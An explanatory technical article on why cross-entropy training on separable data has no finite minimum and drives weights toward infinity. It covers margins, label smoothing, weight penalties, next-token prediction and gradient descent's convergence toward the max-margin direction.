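# Why cross-entropy training pushes weights toward infinity, and what that means for the optimisation theory of classifiers

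## Classifiers, logits and the cross-entropy loss

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs by kind of animal, emails by whether they are spam, or passages of text by the word that comes next. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and engineers usually train them with the cross-entropy loss, a number that is small when the network gives high probability to the right answers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to lower this loss. If the network can classify the training data perfectly, no finite setting of the weights minimises the loss, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers it further. But much of the theory of why training works assumes that a best setting exists, often close to where training starts.

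### From weights to probabilities

For each input, a network that classifies into K classes computes K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. In the simplest model, each logit is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes this model for 28 by 28 pixel photographs of clothing in ten classes. The model takes 784 numbers as input and outputs ten logits, so it has 7,840 weights and 10 constants. (From here on, "the weights" includes such constants.) A deep network does much more computation first, but its last layer usually has this same form.

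Logits can be negative, and they need not sum to 1. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability because the exponential is an increasing function. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number therefore doesn't change the prediction, though it can change the probabilities a great deal. Because an exponential is never zero, finite logits never produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

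### The loss on one example

Each training example carries a label. Written as a one-hot label, it is a list of K target probabilities t_1, …, t_K, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The cross-entropy between targets and predictions is minus the sum of t_k log p_k (logarithms here are natural). With a one-hot label a single term survives. If y is the correct class, the loss on the example is

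ℓ = −log p_y

This loss is always positive. It approaches 0 as p_y approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Its sum over the training examples is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the observed labels together, so minimising this sum is maximum likelihood estimation.

Substituting the softmax formula and dividing through by exp(z_y) gives a more useful form:

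ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_j))), with the sum over all the wrong classes j

With two classes, the sum has one term. Let f be the first logit minus the second, and let the label y now be +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−yf)), the logistic loss.

The margin of an example is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Call it m. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and with two classes it is simply yf. In the sum above, the largest term is exp(−m) and there are K − 1 terms in all, so

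log(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ ℓ ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m))

A small loss therefore implies a large margin, and vice versa. A misclassified example has a margin of zero or less, so its loss is at least log 2, about 0.693. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use this to show that every training example must be classified correctly once the loss summed over the training set drops below log 2. The loss is still above zero at that point, and training can continue to lower it.

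### Three classes in numbers

For logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table shows the same logits multiplied by 2 and by 10, and in each case gives the loss when the correct class is the first and when it is the second.

| Logits | Probabilities | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct |
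|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | 0.000045 | 10.000045 |

Scaling the logits changes the loss but not the prediction, which is class 1 in every row. When class 1 is correct, the margin goes from 1 to 2 to 10 and the loss drops by a factor of about nine thousand. When class 2 is correct, the margin goes from −1 to −2 to −10 and the loss rises. If c is the scaling factor, the loss in each row is exactly c higher when class 2 is correct than when class 1 is, because the class 2 logit is c below the class 1 logit. For large c, the loss on a correctly classified example therefore shrinks like exp(−c), while the loss on a misclassified one grows roughly in proportion to c.

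### Square loss

The square loss, an older alternative to cross-entropy, sums the squared differences (z_k − t_k)² between logits and targets over the K classes. In the example with class 1 correct, the targets are (1, 0, 0), and logits (2, 1, 0) give a loss of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Doubling the logits raises the loss to 13, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 461. The minimum is zero, at the finite logits (1, 0, 0). With two classes and labels y of +1 and −1, the square loss (f − y)² equals (m − 1)², where m = yf is the margin. This is lowest at m = 1 and rises on both sides, whereas the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)) keeps decreasing as m grows.

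Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, notes that square loss is standard for predicting quantities but rare for classification. One practical drawback, as *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) points out, is that a model trained with square loss on its logits defines no probabilities over the classes, so we can't score it by cross-entropy. We could apply the square loss to the softmax probabilities instead, but then, as with cross-entropy, there is no minimum at finite logits, because no finite logits give a probability of 1. This variant also has a small gradient on confident mistakes. With two classes, its slope with respect to the margin tends to 0 as the margin goes to minus infinity, whereas the slope of cross-entropy tends to −1. Below, "square loss" means the version on the logits.

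### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Let w be the list of all the weights and ℒ(w) the training loss, meaning the cross-entropy summed or averaged over the training examples. The weight norm ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The gradient ∇ℒ(w) is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step the other way:

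w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℒ(w(t))

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, or a variant such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, p_k − t_k. At logits (2, 1, 0) with class 1 correct, the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a small gradient-descent step taken directly on the logits raises the first and lowers the other two. At (20, 10, 0) the signs are the same, but no slope exceeds 0.00005 in size. The push towards a larger margin is then very weak, but it never reaches zero at finite logits.

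Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. The weights then move along a smooth path in continuous time:

dw/dt = −∇ℒ(w)

Along gradient flow, the chain rule gives the loss's rate of change as ∇ℒ · dw/dt = −‖∇ℒ‖². This is never positive, so the loss cannot rise. A finite gradient step, however, can overshoot and raise the loss. Proofs about gradient flow are therefore shorter, but they do not automatically carry over to training with finite steps.

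### Training loss, test error and test loss

Three quantities recur throughout, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss. The test error is the share of examples outside the training set that the classifier gets wrong, and for most purposes it is what users care about. The test loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the same examples. Researchers often report the test error and test loss on a validation set, which is data held back from training to guide choices such as when to stop.

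Test error depends only on which logit is largest, but test loss also depends on the size of the logits, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test set has ten examples, each with logits (2, 1, 0), and the correct class is class 1 for nine of them and class 2 for the tenth. The test error is 10% and the test loss is 0.508. Doubling the logits lowers the test loss to 0.343, while multiplying the original logits by ten raises it to 1.000. The test error stays at 10% throughout, so a rising test loss does not prove that a classifier is making more mistakes. The test loss is lowest when the original logits are multiplied by about 2.4, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.91, close to the share of examples in which class 1 is correct. Beyond that factor, scaling up the logits increases the loss on the misclassified example by more than it reduces the total loss on the other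 nine.

Test error is also an estimate of the error rate on the population the examples come from. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the true rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case, when the error rate is near one half. At an error rate of 10%, the margin for the same test set is about 0.6 points either way, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two training methods may be due to the choice of test examples.

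### Why networks can fit their training labels

Cross-entropy causes trouble when the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gives every training example a positive margin. This is often a special case for a small linear model, but it is common for modern networks because they tend to be over-parameterised, with more weights than training examples, often many times more.

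In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how far this capacity goes by replacing the true labels of image datasets with random ones. They trained a network of about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, without data augmentation or weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step. The network reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. Trained the same way on the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of the training settings. One exception was an older architecture that failed to converge on random labels when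 trained with weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a construction that shows why the number of weights matters. Given n distinct inputs with d features each, they choose a direction (d numbers) along which all n inputs land at different positions, and sort the inputs by position. They then build n hidden units, each of which outputs zero up to its own threshold and rises linearly after it, with one threshold just before each input. The first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so n output weights can be solved for one at a time to match any n targets. The network has 2n + d weights in total. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Experiments show that gradient descent finds such weights in practice, and this finding has held up well. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that classification models can typically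 fit every training example, even in datasets of millions.

No classifier can label every training example correctly if the same input appears twice with different labels. This often happens in next-word prediction, because the same opening words can have several continuations.

### A loss with no lowest point

Multiplying the last layer's weights by some c greater than 1 multiplies every logit, and therefore every margin, by c. On separable data, once all the margins are positive, this lowers the loss on every training example, so no finite weights minimise the training loss. The loss can get arbitrarily close to its infimum (greatest lower bound) of zero but never reach it.

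Cross-entropy with a one-hot label has no minimum at finite logits because K − 1 of the label's K entries are zero. Dudík, Schapire and Telgarsky (2022), in *Convex Analysis at Infinity*, consider the cross-entropy of a single example with arbitrary target probabilities. If every target is positive, the loss has a minimum at logits equal to the logarithms of the targets. With targets (0, 1/3, 2/3), the second and third logits can equal log 1/3 and log 2/3, but the first has to go to minus infinity for its class to get probability zero.

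Gradient descent with small enough steps keeps reducing such a loss, but Belkin observes that any procedure that drives the loss towards zero must eventually leave every ball of fixed radius in the space of weights. Optimisation theory usually describes an algorithm approaching a minimum and bounds how long that takes, whereas this loss has no minimum. The resulting classifier depends on the path the weights take and on when training stops.

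## When cross-entropy has no finite minimum

A loss can have an infimum without having a minimum, because it can approach a value that it never reaches. For example, a model with one weight w, trained on a single example with one feature equal to 1 and the label +1, has the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−w)). This loss is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It approaches 0 as w grows but is positive at every finite w, so its infimum is 0 and it has no minimum.

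Two proofs extend this to whole training sets. A scaling argument shows that no finite weights minimise the loss. A gradient argument shows that, in a linear model, the gradient is also never zero at finite weights.

### Scaling up a correct classifier

Suppose that a linear classifier with weights w* gives each of n training examples a positive margin, and let γ be the smallest of these margins. The weights cw*, for a positive number c, give margins c times as large. By the earlier upper bound, the loss on an example with margin m is at most log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m)), and log(1 + x) never exceeds x. Summing over the examples gives

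0 < ℒ(cw*) ≤ n(K − 1) exp(−cγ)

The right-hand side tends to 0 as c grows, so the infimum of the loss is 0. But with finite weights, the loss is a sum of n positive numbers, so it never equals 0. With 50,000 examples in ten classes and γ = 1, a factor of c = 20 brings the loss below 0.001.

The same argument works for many deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by c multiplies its output by c. In a ReLU network with L layers and no added constants, multiplying all the weights by c therefore multiplies the first layer's outputs by c, the second layer's by c², and the logits by c^L. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its logits by 8. Lyu and Li call a network that scales this way homogeneous of order L. The proof above holds for these networks with c^L in place of c.

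Constants in the hidden layers break this property, but scaling the last layer alone still works. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use this reasoning to explain a training run of ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10. Once the training error is zero, the last hidden layer's outputs must be linearly separable, so lengthening the last layer's weight vectors lowers the loss. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) proves that lengthening the feature vector of a correctly classified example also lowers its loss.

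The scaling argument only compares points along a single ray, so it does not rule out finite weights where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops short of the infimum.

### The gradient never vanishes

For linear models, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, close this gap in a few lines. Take two classes and a linear model without a constant term (a feature that always equals 1 can supply one). Reverse the sign of every input labelled −1, so that the margin of example n is simply w·x_n. Write ℓ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)) for the logistic loss. Its slope is ℓ′(u) = −1/(1 + exp(u)), which is negative at every finite u. The gradient of the total loss is

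∇ℒ(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·x_n) x_n

Now let w* be any vector that separates the data, so that w*·x_n > 0 for every n. Its inner product with the gradient is

w*·∇ℒ(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·x_n) (w*·x_n)

Each term is a negative number times a positive one, so the sum is negative. A zero gradient would make the sum zero, so the gradient is nonzero at every finite w, including weights that misclassify most of the data.

The same product shows that gradient descent must send the weight norm to infinity, from any starting point. If w* is scaled to length 1 and γ is now its smallest margin, the length of the gradient is at least γ times the sum of the absolute slopes |ℓ′(w·x_n)|. By a standard theorem, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step drives the gradient of a smooth loss like this one to zero. For the logistic loss, the step must be below 8/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs.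 Every slope must then tend to zero, which for the logistic loss happens only if every margin tends to infinity. The weight norm therefore diverges and the loss tends to 0. The proof doesn't use convexity, and it covers any smooth loss that keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows and whose slope doesn't tend to zero at very negative margins.

Nacson and colleagues prove the corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent. Each step adds positive multiples of some of the x_n to the weights, so w*·w(t) increases at every step. Either it grows without bound, or the slopes of the loss go to zero because the margins grow without bound. In both cases the weight norm diverges, for any fixed step size. Their proof that the loss also converges to zero requires a small step size.

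With K classes the calculation changes little. Let p_nk be the probability that the current weights give class k on example n, and let z*_nk be the logits that a separating classifier gives. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability minus the target, so the inner product of the gradient with the separating weights is

−Σ_n Σ_k p_nk (z*_ny − z*_nk)

where y is the correct class of example n and k runs over the wrong classes. All the probabilities and all the differences are positive, so the product is again strictly negative.

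In deep networks this fails in general. Consider the network f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), with two weights a and b. At a = b = 0 its gradient is zero, and the loss is stuck at log 2 per example even if the data are separable. For homogeneous networks, though, there is a partial replacement. If q_n(w) is the margin of example n, differentiating q_n(cw) = c^L q_n(w) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives ∇q_n(w)·w = L q_n(w), an identity due to Euler. With two classes it follows that

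w·∇ℒ(w) = L Σ ℓ′(q_n) q_n

This is negative whenever every margin is positive. A homogeneous network therefore has no stationary points at weights that classify the whole training set correctly, though it may have some at weights that misclassify part of it. Lyu and Li use this identity to prove that once the loss falls below their threshold, gradient flow takes the loss to 0 and the weight norm to infinity.

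### What the proofs assume

Both proofs rest on the same four premises:

- The training data are separable by the model.
- The labels are one-hot.
- The logits can grow without limit.
- The training objective contains no penalty on the weights.

Dropping a premise doesn't always restore a finite minimum. Some of the exceptions turn out to be narrower than they look.

### Contradictory and partly separable data

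The simplest data that no classifier can separate is a pair of identical inputs with opposite labels. Any model gives both the same logit difference f, so their combined loss is log(1 + exp(−f)) + log(1 + exp(f)), which is lowest at f = 0, where it equals 2 log 2. If the input appears three times with the label +1 and once with −1, the minimum moves to f = log 3, about 1.10, which gives the label +1 a probability of 0.75. In both cases the loss grows without limit as f goes to either infinity, so the minimum is at a finite f.

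One contradiction, however, doesn't give the rest of the weights a finite optimum. Suppose a linear model has weights a and b. The input (0, 1) appears four times, three times with the label +1 and once with −1, and the input (1, 0) appears once with the label +1. The total loss is

3 log(1 + exp(−b)) + log(1 + exp(b)) + log(1 + exp(−a))

The terms in b have their smallest sum, 2.249, at b = log 3. The term in a falls towards 0 as a grows but never reaches it. So the infimum of the loss is 2.249, and no finite weights attain it. Gradient descent sends b to log 3 and a to infinity.

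Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that every dataset for two-class linear logistic regression splits into a separable set Z and a remainder whose loss has a finite optimum. An example belongs to Z if some vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. Adding these vectors together produces a single vector that gives every example in Z a positive margin and every other example a margin of exactly zero, since any example with a positive margin would itself belong in Z. Any vector that gives one of the remaining examples a positive margin gives another of them a negative margin. Moving far in such a direction therefore makes their loss grow without bound, so they have a finite optimum, which is unique within the space they span. The infimum of the whole loss is the loss of the remaining examples at that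 optimum. The weights converge to the optimum within that space, while outside it they diverge along a direction that separates Z.

Two discs of points, one for each class, illustrate three cases. The weights diverge if the discs lie apart and settle at a finite optimum if they overlap. If the discs just touch at the origin, the point there has a logit of 0 whatever the weights are, so it always contributes log 2 to the loss. All the other points are still separable, so the weights diverge in this case too.

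This means that linear logistic regression has a finite minimum if and only if Z is empty. If Z is not empty, the same gradient argument rules out a finite minimum, because a vector with no negative margins and at least one positive margin has a strictly negative inner product with the gradient everywhere. A finite minimum can therefore fail to exist even when the data are not fully separable, as long as some weight vector gives at least one example a positive margin and no example a negative one.

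Statisticians established this condition long before deep learning. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, sorted datasets into three patterns. In complete separation, some vector classifies every observation correctly. In quasi-complete separation, some vector puts no observation on the wrong side but leaves some exactly on the boundary. All other datasets overlap, and only these have a finite maximum likelihood estimate, which for logistic regression is a minimum of the cross-entropy. The SAS software manual *Regression Action Set* restates the result and warns that the maximum may lie "on the boundary of the parameter space, at infinity". Statisticians who want to interpret individual coefficients have usually treated separation as a problem to fix, and UCLA's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic/probit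 regression* is a guide for people who run into it.

### Labels without zeros

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with targets that are all positive. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it partly because training on one-hot labels keeps increasing the gap between the correct logit and the others. With positive targets, the loss on an example is lowest at finite logits, where the predicted probabilities equal the targets.

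For two classes with targets 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum is at a probability of 0.9 for the labelled class. The logit gap is then log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, about 2.2. We can get the same answer by writing the loss in terms of the margin, as *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does:

0.1m + log(1 + exp(−m))

The second term is the ordinary logistic loss. Smoothing adds the first, which increases the loss by a fixed amount for each unit of margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + exp(m)) = 0.1, so exp(m) = 9, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.325. Increasing the margin beyond this point raises the loss, even though the example is correctly classified.

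*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) shows that with K classes, a target of 1 − ε for the correct class and ε/(K − 1) for each of the others gives a best gap of log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this is about 9.1. In a network trained with smoothing, the gaps between the largest logit and the average of the others on validation images clustered around that value. The original method instead spreads ε over all K classes, including the correct one. This barely changes the best gap with 1,000 classes, but with two classes and ε = 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05 and the best gap rises from log 9 (about 2.2) to log 19 (about 2.9).

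Finite optimal logits do not guarantee finite optimal weights. In a linear model, smoothing guarantees a finite minimum on any data, because the loss increases without limit in every direction that changes a difference between logits. A deep network also has one if some finite weights produce the ideal logits on every training example. A wide enough network has such weights when the training inputs are distinct, because the construction by Zhang and colleagues can match any set of targets on them.

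### Logits of bounded size

Some face-recognition and image networks limit the logits by design. *Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification* (2021) describes a normalised softmax in which each class has a weight vector of length 1, the feature vector has a fixed length S, and there are no bias terms. The logit of a class is then S times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it lies between −S and S. For fixed features, the possible class vectors form a closed and bounded set, so cross-entropy has a minimum on it because the loss is continuous.

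The price is a loss that stays well above zero if S is small. With equally common classes, the best arrangement spreads the K class vectors as evenly as possible, so that the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), and points every feature vector along its own class vector. The correct class then gets the probability

P = 1/(1 + (K − 1) exp(−SK/(K − 1)))

For ten classes and S = 1, the formula gives a probability of only 0.25, so the loss is 1.38 even though every example is classified perfectly. *Deep Hyperspherical Learning* (2017) reports that in practice the loss is very hard to make small when features have length 1, and that a much larger radius remedies this. Solving the formula for S gives the smallest scale that allows a chosen probability, a bound that also appears in the face-recognition paper *CosFace* (2018). A probability of 0.99 requires S to be at least 6.1 with ten classes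 and 11.5 with a thousand. If training can also adjust S, the scaling argument applies to S itself, and the loss again has no finite minimum.

Bounding the logits does not by itself guarantee a finite minimum. Suppose a model has one weight w and its logit is S·tanh(w), where S > 0. The logit is below S for every finite w, so the loss on a positive example stays above log(1 + exp(−S)). As w increases, tanh(w) approaches 1 without reaching it, so the loss keeps falling and no finite w minimises it. The bound raises the infimum of the loss above zero, but a minimum also requires finite weights that reach the bound.

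### A penalty on the weights

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, for some positive λ. A finite minimum then exists for any network whose outputs depend continuously on its weights, whether or not the data are separable. The all-zero weights have no penalty and a finite loss ℒ(0). Since cross-entropy is never negative, any w with (λ/2)‖w‖² larger than ℒ(0) has a higher total loss than the all-zero weights. Any minimum must therefore lie in the closed ball of weights with norm at most √(2ℒ(0)/λ), and a continuous function always has a minimum on a closed ball.

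For the single example at the start of this section, the penalised loss is log(1 + exp(−w)) + (λ/2)w². Its minimum is at w = 1.6 for λ = 0.1, at 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and at 9.3 for λ = 0.00001. The minimum is finite for every positive λ, but it moves towards infinity as λ goes to zero. In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) add an arbitrarily small penalty on each layer of a deep network and then let it shrink. They do this because a theorem they want to apply requires a finite equilibrium, which losses like cross-entropy lack. They note that training takes longer to reach the equilibrium when the penalty is smaller.

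The penalty has to cover all the layers for a finite minimum to exist. If it covers only the last layer of a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the first layer's weights by c² and dividing the last layer's by c multiplies the logits by c and divides the penalty by c². On separable data, the cross-entropy and the penalty can therefore both approach zero as c grows. The infimum is again 0, and no finite weights attain it.

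A hard limit on the norm of the weights also produces a minimum, since it too restricts them to a closed ball. For linear models on separable data, that minimum lies on the edge of the ball because the gradient is never zero inside it.

### Next-word prediction

Language-model training data often violates the separability premise, because different tokens (words or pieces of words) can follow the same context. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses what happens to the minimum in this case. It keeps the vector that represents each context fixed and trains only the last layer, a matrix W that turns this vector into one logit per token.

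For each distinct context in the training data, the observed frequencies of the tokens that follow it act as target probabilities. The training loss is the entropy of the observed continuations plus a term that measures the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies. That term is never negative and is zero only if the frequencies agree exactly, so the entropy is a lower bound on the loss. The bound is positive if more than one distinct token follows any context.

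Suppose a context is followed by "doctor" three times and by "lawyer" once, and the only other token in the vocabulary is "run". The target probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and their entropy is 0.562. The logit of "doctor" has to exceed that of "lawyer" by log 3 to match the first two targets, the same finite gap as for the contradictory labels above. But the logit of "run" has to go to minus infinity to match the third. If it is r below the logit of "lawyer", the loss exceeds the entropy by log(1 + exp(−r)/4), which is 0.0017 at r = 5, 0.00001 at r = 10, and positive for every finite r.

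A single matrix W has to do this for every context in the training set. Thrampoulidis states two conditions. Compatibility means that some matrix reproduces the correct log-ratios between the observed tokens in each context. Separability means that another matrix gives the observed tokens in each context equal logits and every unobserved token a logit at least 1 lower. Adding γ times the separating matrix to the compatible one preserves the observed ratios and shrinks the unobserved tokens' probabilities like exp(−γ). As γ grows, the loss approaches the entropy but stays strictly above it at every finite W.

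Under gradient descent with a small fixed step size, the weights converge to a finite matrix in the subspace that controls the probability ratios between observed tokens. In the rest of the space, they diverge in a direction that separates observed tokens from unobserved ones. If every context has exactly one continuation, the entropy is zero, the finite part vanishes, and the problem reduces to ordinary classification with one-hot labels.

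It is less clear how far this carries over to real language models. Both conditions are guaranteed to hold if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. A model with a few thousand dimensions and billions of contexts has far too few dimensions for that guarantee to apply. The conditions can still hold without it, as in one of the paper's numerical examples, which has three contexts in two dimensions. Thrampoulidis also points out that a nonlinear model could meet the conditions with far fewer dimensions, though the theorem about gradient descent does not cover that case.

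The loss can lack a finite minimum under much weaker conditions than the full theorem requires. Compatibility determines whether the loss can approach the entropy, but the separating matrix alone rules out a finite minimum, because its inner product with the gradient is strictly negative at every finite W, for the same reason as in ordinary classification. Even a single vocabulary token that never occurs as a continuation in the training data can be enough. If the last layer has an adjustable constant for each token, lowering that token's constant always reduces the loss, so no finite value is optimal.

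## How fast the weights grow, and in what direction

The one-weight model from the previous section has an exact solution under gradient flow. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−w)), so the weight moves at the speed

dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(w) and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + exp(w) = t + 1

As t grows, exp(w) makes up almost all of the left-hand side, so w gets close to log t. It is 2.18 at t = 10, 6.90 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The loss is close to exp(−w), so it falls like 1/t. Training from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 divides the loss by a thousand but only doubles the weight, and doubling it again takes until t = 10^12. The weight has no upper limit, but it doesn't pass 30 until about t = 10^13.

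### The max-margin theorem

With several weights, the weight vector also has a direction, which alone determines the predictions of a linear two-class classifier. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data settles on one particular direction. As before, reverse the sign of every input labelled −1, so that the margin of example n is w·x_n. Let ŵ be the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It points in the max-margin direction, and the largest smallest margin that any vector of length 1 can achieve is 1/‖ŵ‖. From any starting point, and with any fixed step size small enough for convergence, the weights follow

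w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The length of the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t, and for almost every dataset it stays bounded. Since log t outgrows the remainder, the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. The starting point and the step size affect only the remainder.

The reason lies in how the gradient weights the examples. Every margin tends to infinity, and at a large margin m the slope of the logistic loss is close to −exp(−m). The negative gradient is therefore close to

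Σ exp(−w·x_n) x_n

Suppose that w is roughly g·u, where u is a fixed vector and g is a growing number. Example n then has weight exp(−g u·x_n) in the gradient sum. If one example has u·x_n = 1 and another has u·x_n = 2, the first outweighs the second by a factor of exp(g), which is about 22,000 at g = 10. The examples with the smallest margin, known as support vectors, eventually supply nearly all of the gradient, so the steps consist almost entirely of positive multiples of support vectors. Because the weights grow without bound, these steps eventually outweigh the starting point and the early training, and the limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.

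Scale this direction so that the smallest margin is 1, and call the result ŵ = Σ α_n x_n, where α_n is zero for every example with a margin above 1. No shorter vector can do the same job. If v is any vector with all margins at least 1, then

ŵ·v = Σ α_n (x_n·v) ≥ Σ α_n = Σ α_n (x_n·ŵ) = ‖ŵ‖²

and since ŵ·v is at most ‖ŵ‖‖v‖, v is at least as long as ŵ.

A consistency check gives the growth rate. If w is about ŵ log t, a support vector has a margin of about log t and a slope of about 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to about log t, which matches the assumption. An example with margin 2 under ŵ has a slope of about 1/t². These slopes have a finite sum, so the example contributes only to the bounded remainder. This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof instead substitutes ŵ log t into the gradient-descent update and shows that the remainder stays small.

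Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a dataset in the plane. Two of its support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and the other two are their mirror images through the origin, labelled −1. Twelve other points lie away from the margin. Here ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the sum of the two positive support vectors, and it gives all four support vectors a margin of 1. Its length is 0.707, so the largest minimum margin a unit vector can achieve is √2, or 1.414.

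With only the four support vectors, gradient flow from the origin again has an exact solution. By symmetry, the two weights stay equal and all four margins equal m, where m + exp(m) = 8t + 1. At t = 1,000 the weights are (4.49, 4.49), while ŵ log t is (3.45, 3.45). The remainder is about (1.04, 1.04), and it hardly changes from then on.

If the model has a constant term, supplied by a feature that always equals 1, the limit minimises the squared length of the weights including the constant. A standard support vector machine leaves the constant out, so the two solutions generally differ. For K classes and the cross-entropy loss, Soudry and colleagues prove that each class's weight vector also grows like log t for almost every dataset. The limiting vectors are those with the smallest total squared length that put the correct logit at least 1 above every other.

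The loss also needs an exponential tail for the weights to converge to the max-margin direction. The logistic loss and the exponential loss exp(−m) both have one, so they lead to the same direction even though they behave very differently on misclassified examples. Losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin direction. If the slope falls like 1/m², an example with half the margin of another counts only four times as much in the gradient, however large the weights become, so the easier example keeps affecting the direction.

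### How slowly the direction settles

The theorem allows a remainder that never shrinks. If the only training example is (1, 0) with label +1 and the weights start at w = (0, 1), every gradient is a multiple of the input, so the second weight stays at 1 while the first follows the one-weight solution. The direction of the weights approaches the max-margin direction, (1, 0), only because the first weight grows without bound.

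| Time t | First weight | Loss | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 90° |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 25° |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 8.2° |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0000010 | 4.1° |
| 10^12 | 27.6 | 10^−12 | 2.1° |

Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss falls like 1/t. For almost every dataset, the distance between the unit vectors in the weight and max-margin directions shrinks like 1/log t. The classifier's smallest margin, divided by the weight norm, approaches its best possible value at the same rate. Late in training, halving the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction therefore means squaring the training time. To get close to that direction, training may have to continue until the loss is exponentially small.

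The exceptional datasets contain a support vector whose coefficient α_n is zero, so it lies at the smallest margin but contributes nothing to ŵ. For these datasets, the proven convergence rate for the direction is slower, at log log t / log t. With probability 1, data drawn from a continuous distribution contain no such support vector.

Much of the slowness comes from the steps shrinking along with the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its size removes this effect. Soudry and colleagues report that a follow-up method of this kind closes the margin gap at a rate of log t / √t for the exponential loss. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.014 at t = 1,000,000, compared with 0.072 for 1/log t.

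### The early phase

In the table above, the angle falls from 90° to 25° by t = 10, then takes until t = 1,000,000 to reach 4°. The rate 1/log t describes only the slow later phase. Bao (2026) analyses the earlier phase in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*.

Split the weights into their norm r and their direction u, a vector of length 1. Under gradient flow, the part of the gradient along u changes the norm, and the part at right angles to u turns the direction:

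du/dt = −(1/r) × (the part of ∇ℒ at right angles to u)

Early on, the gradient is large and the weight norm is small, so the direction can turn quickly. Later, the gradient's length is about 1/t and the weight norm is about log t, so the direction turns at a rate of at most about 1/(t log t). Integrating this rate gives log log t, which grows by only 0.69 between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

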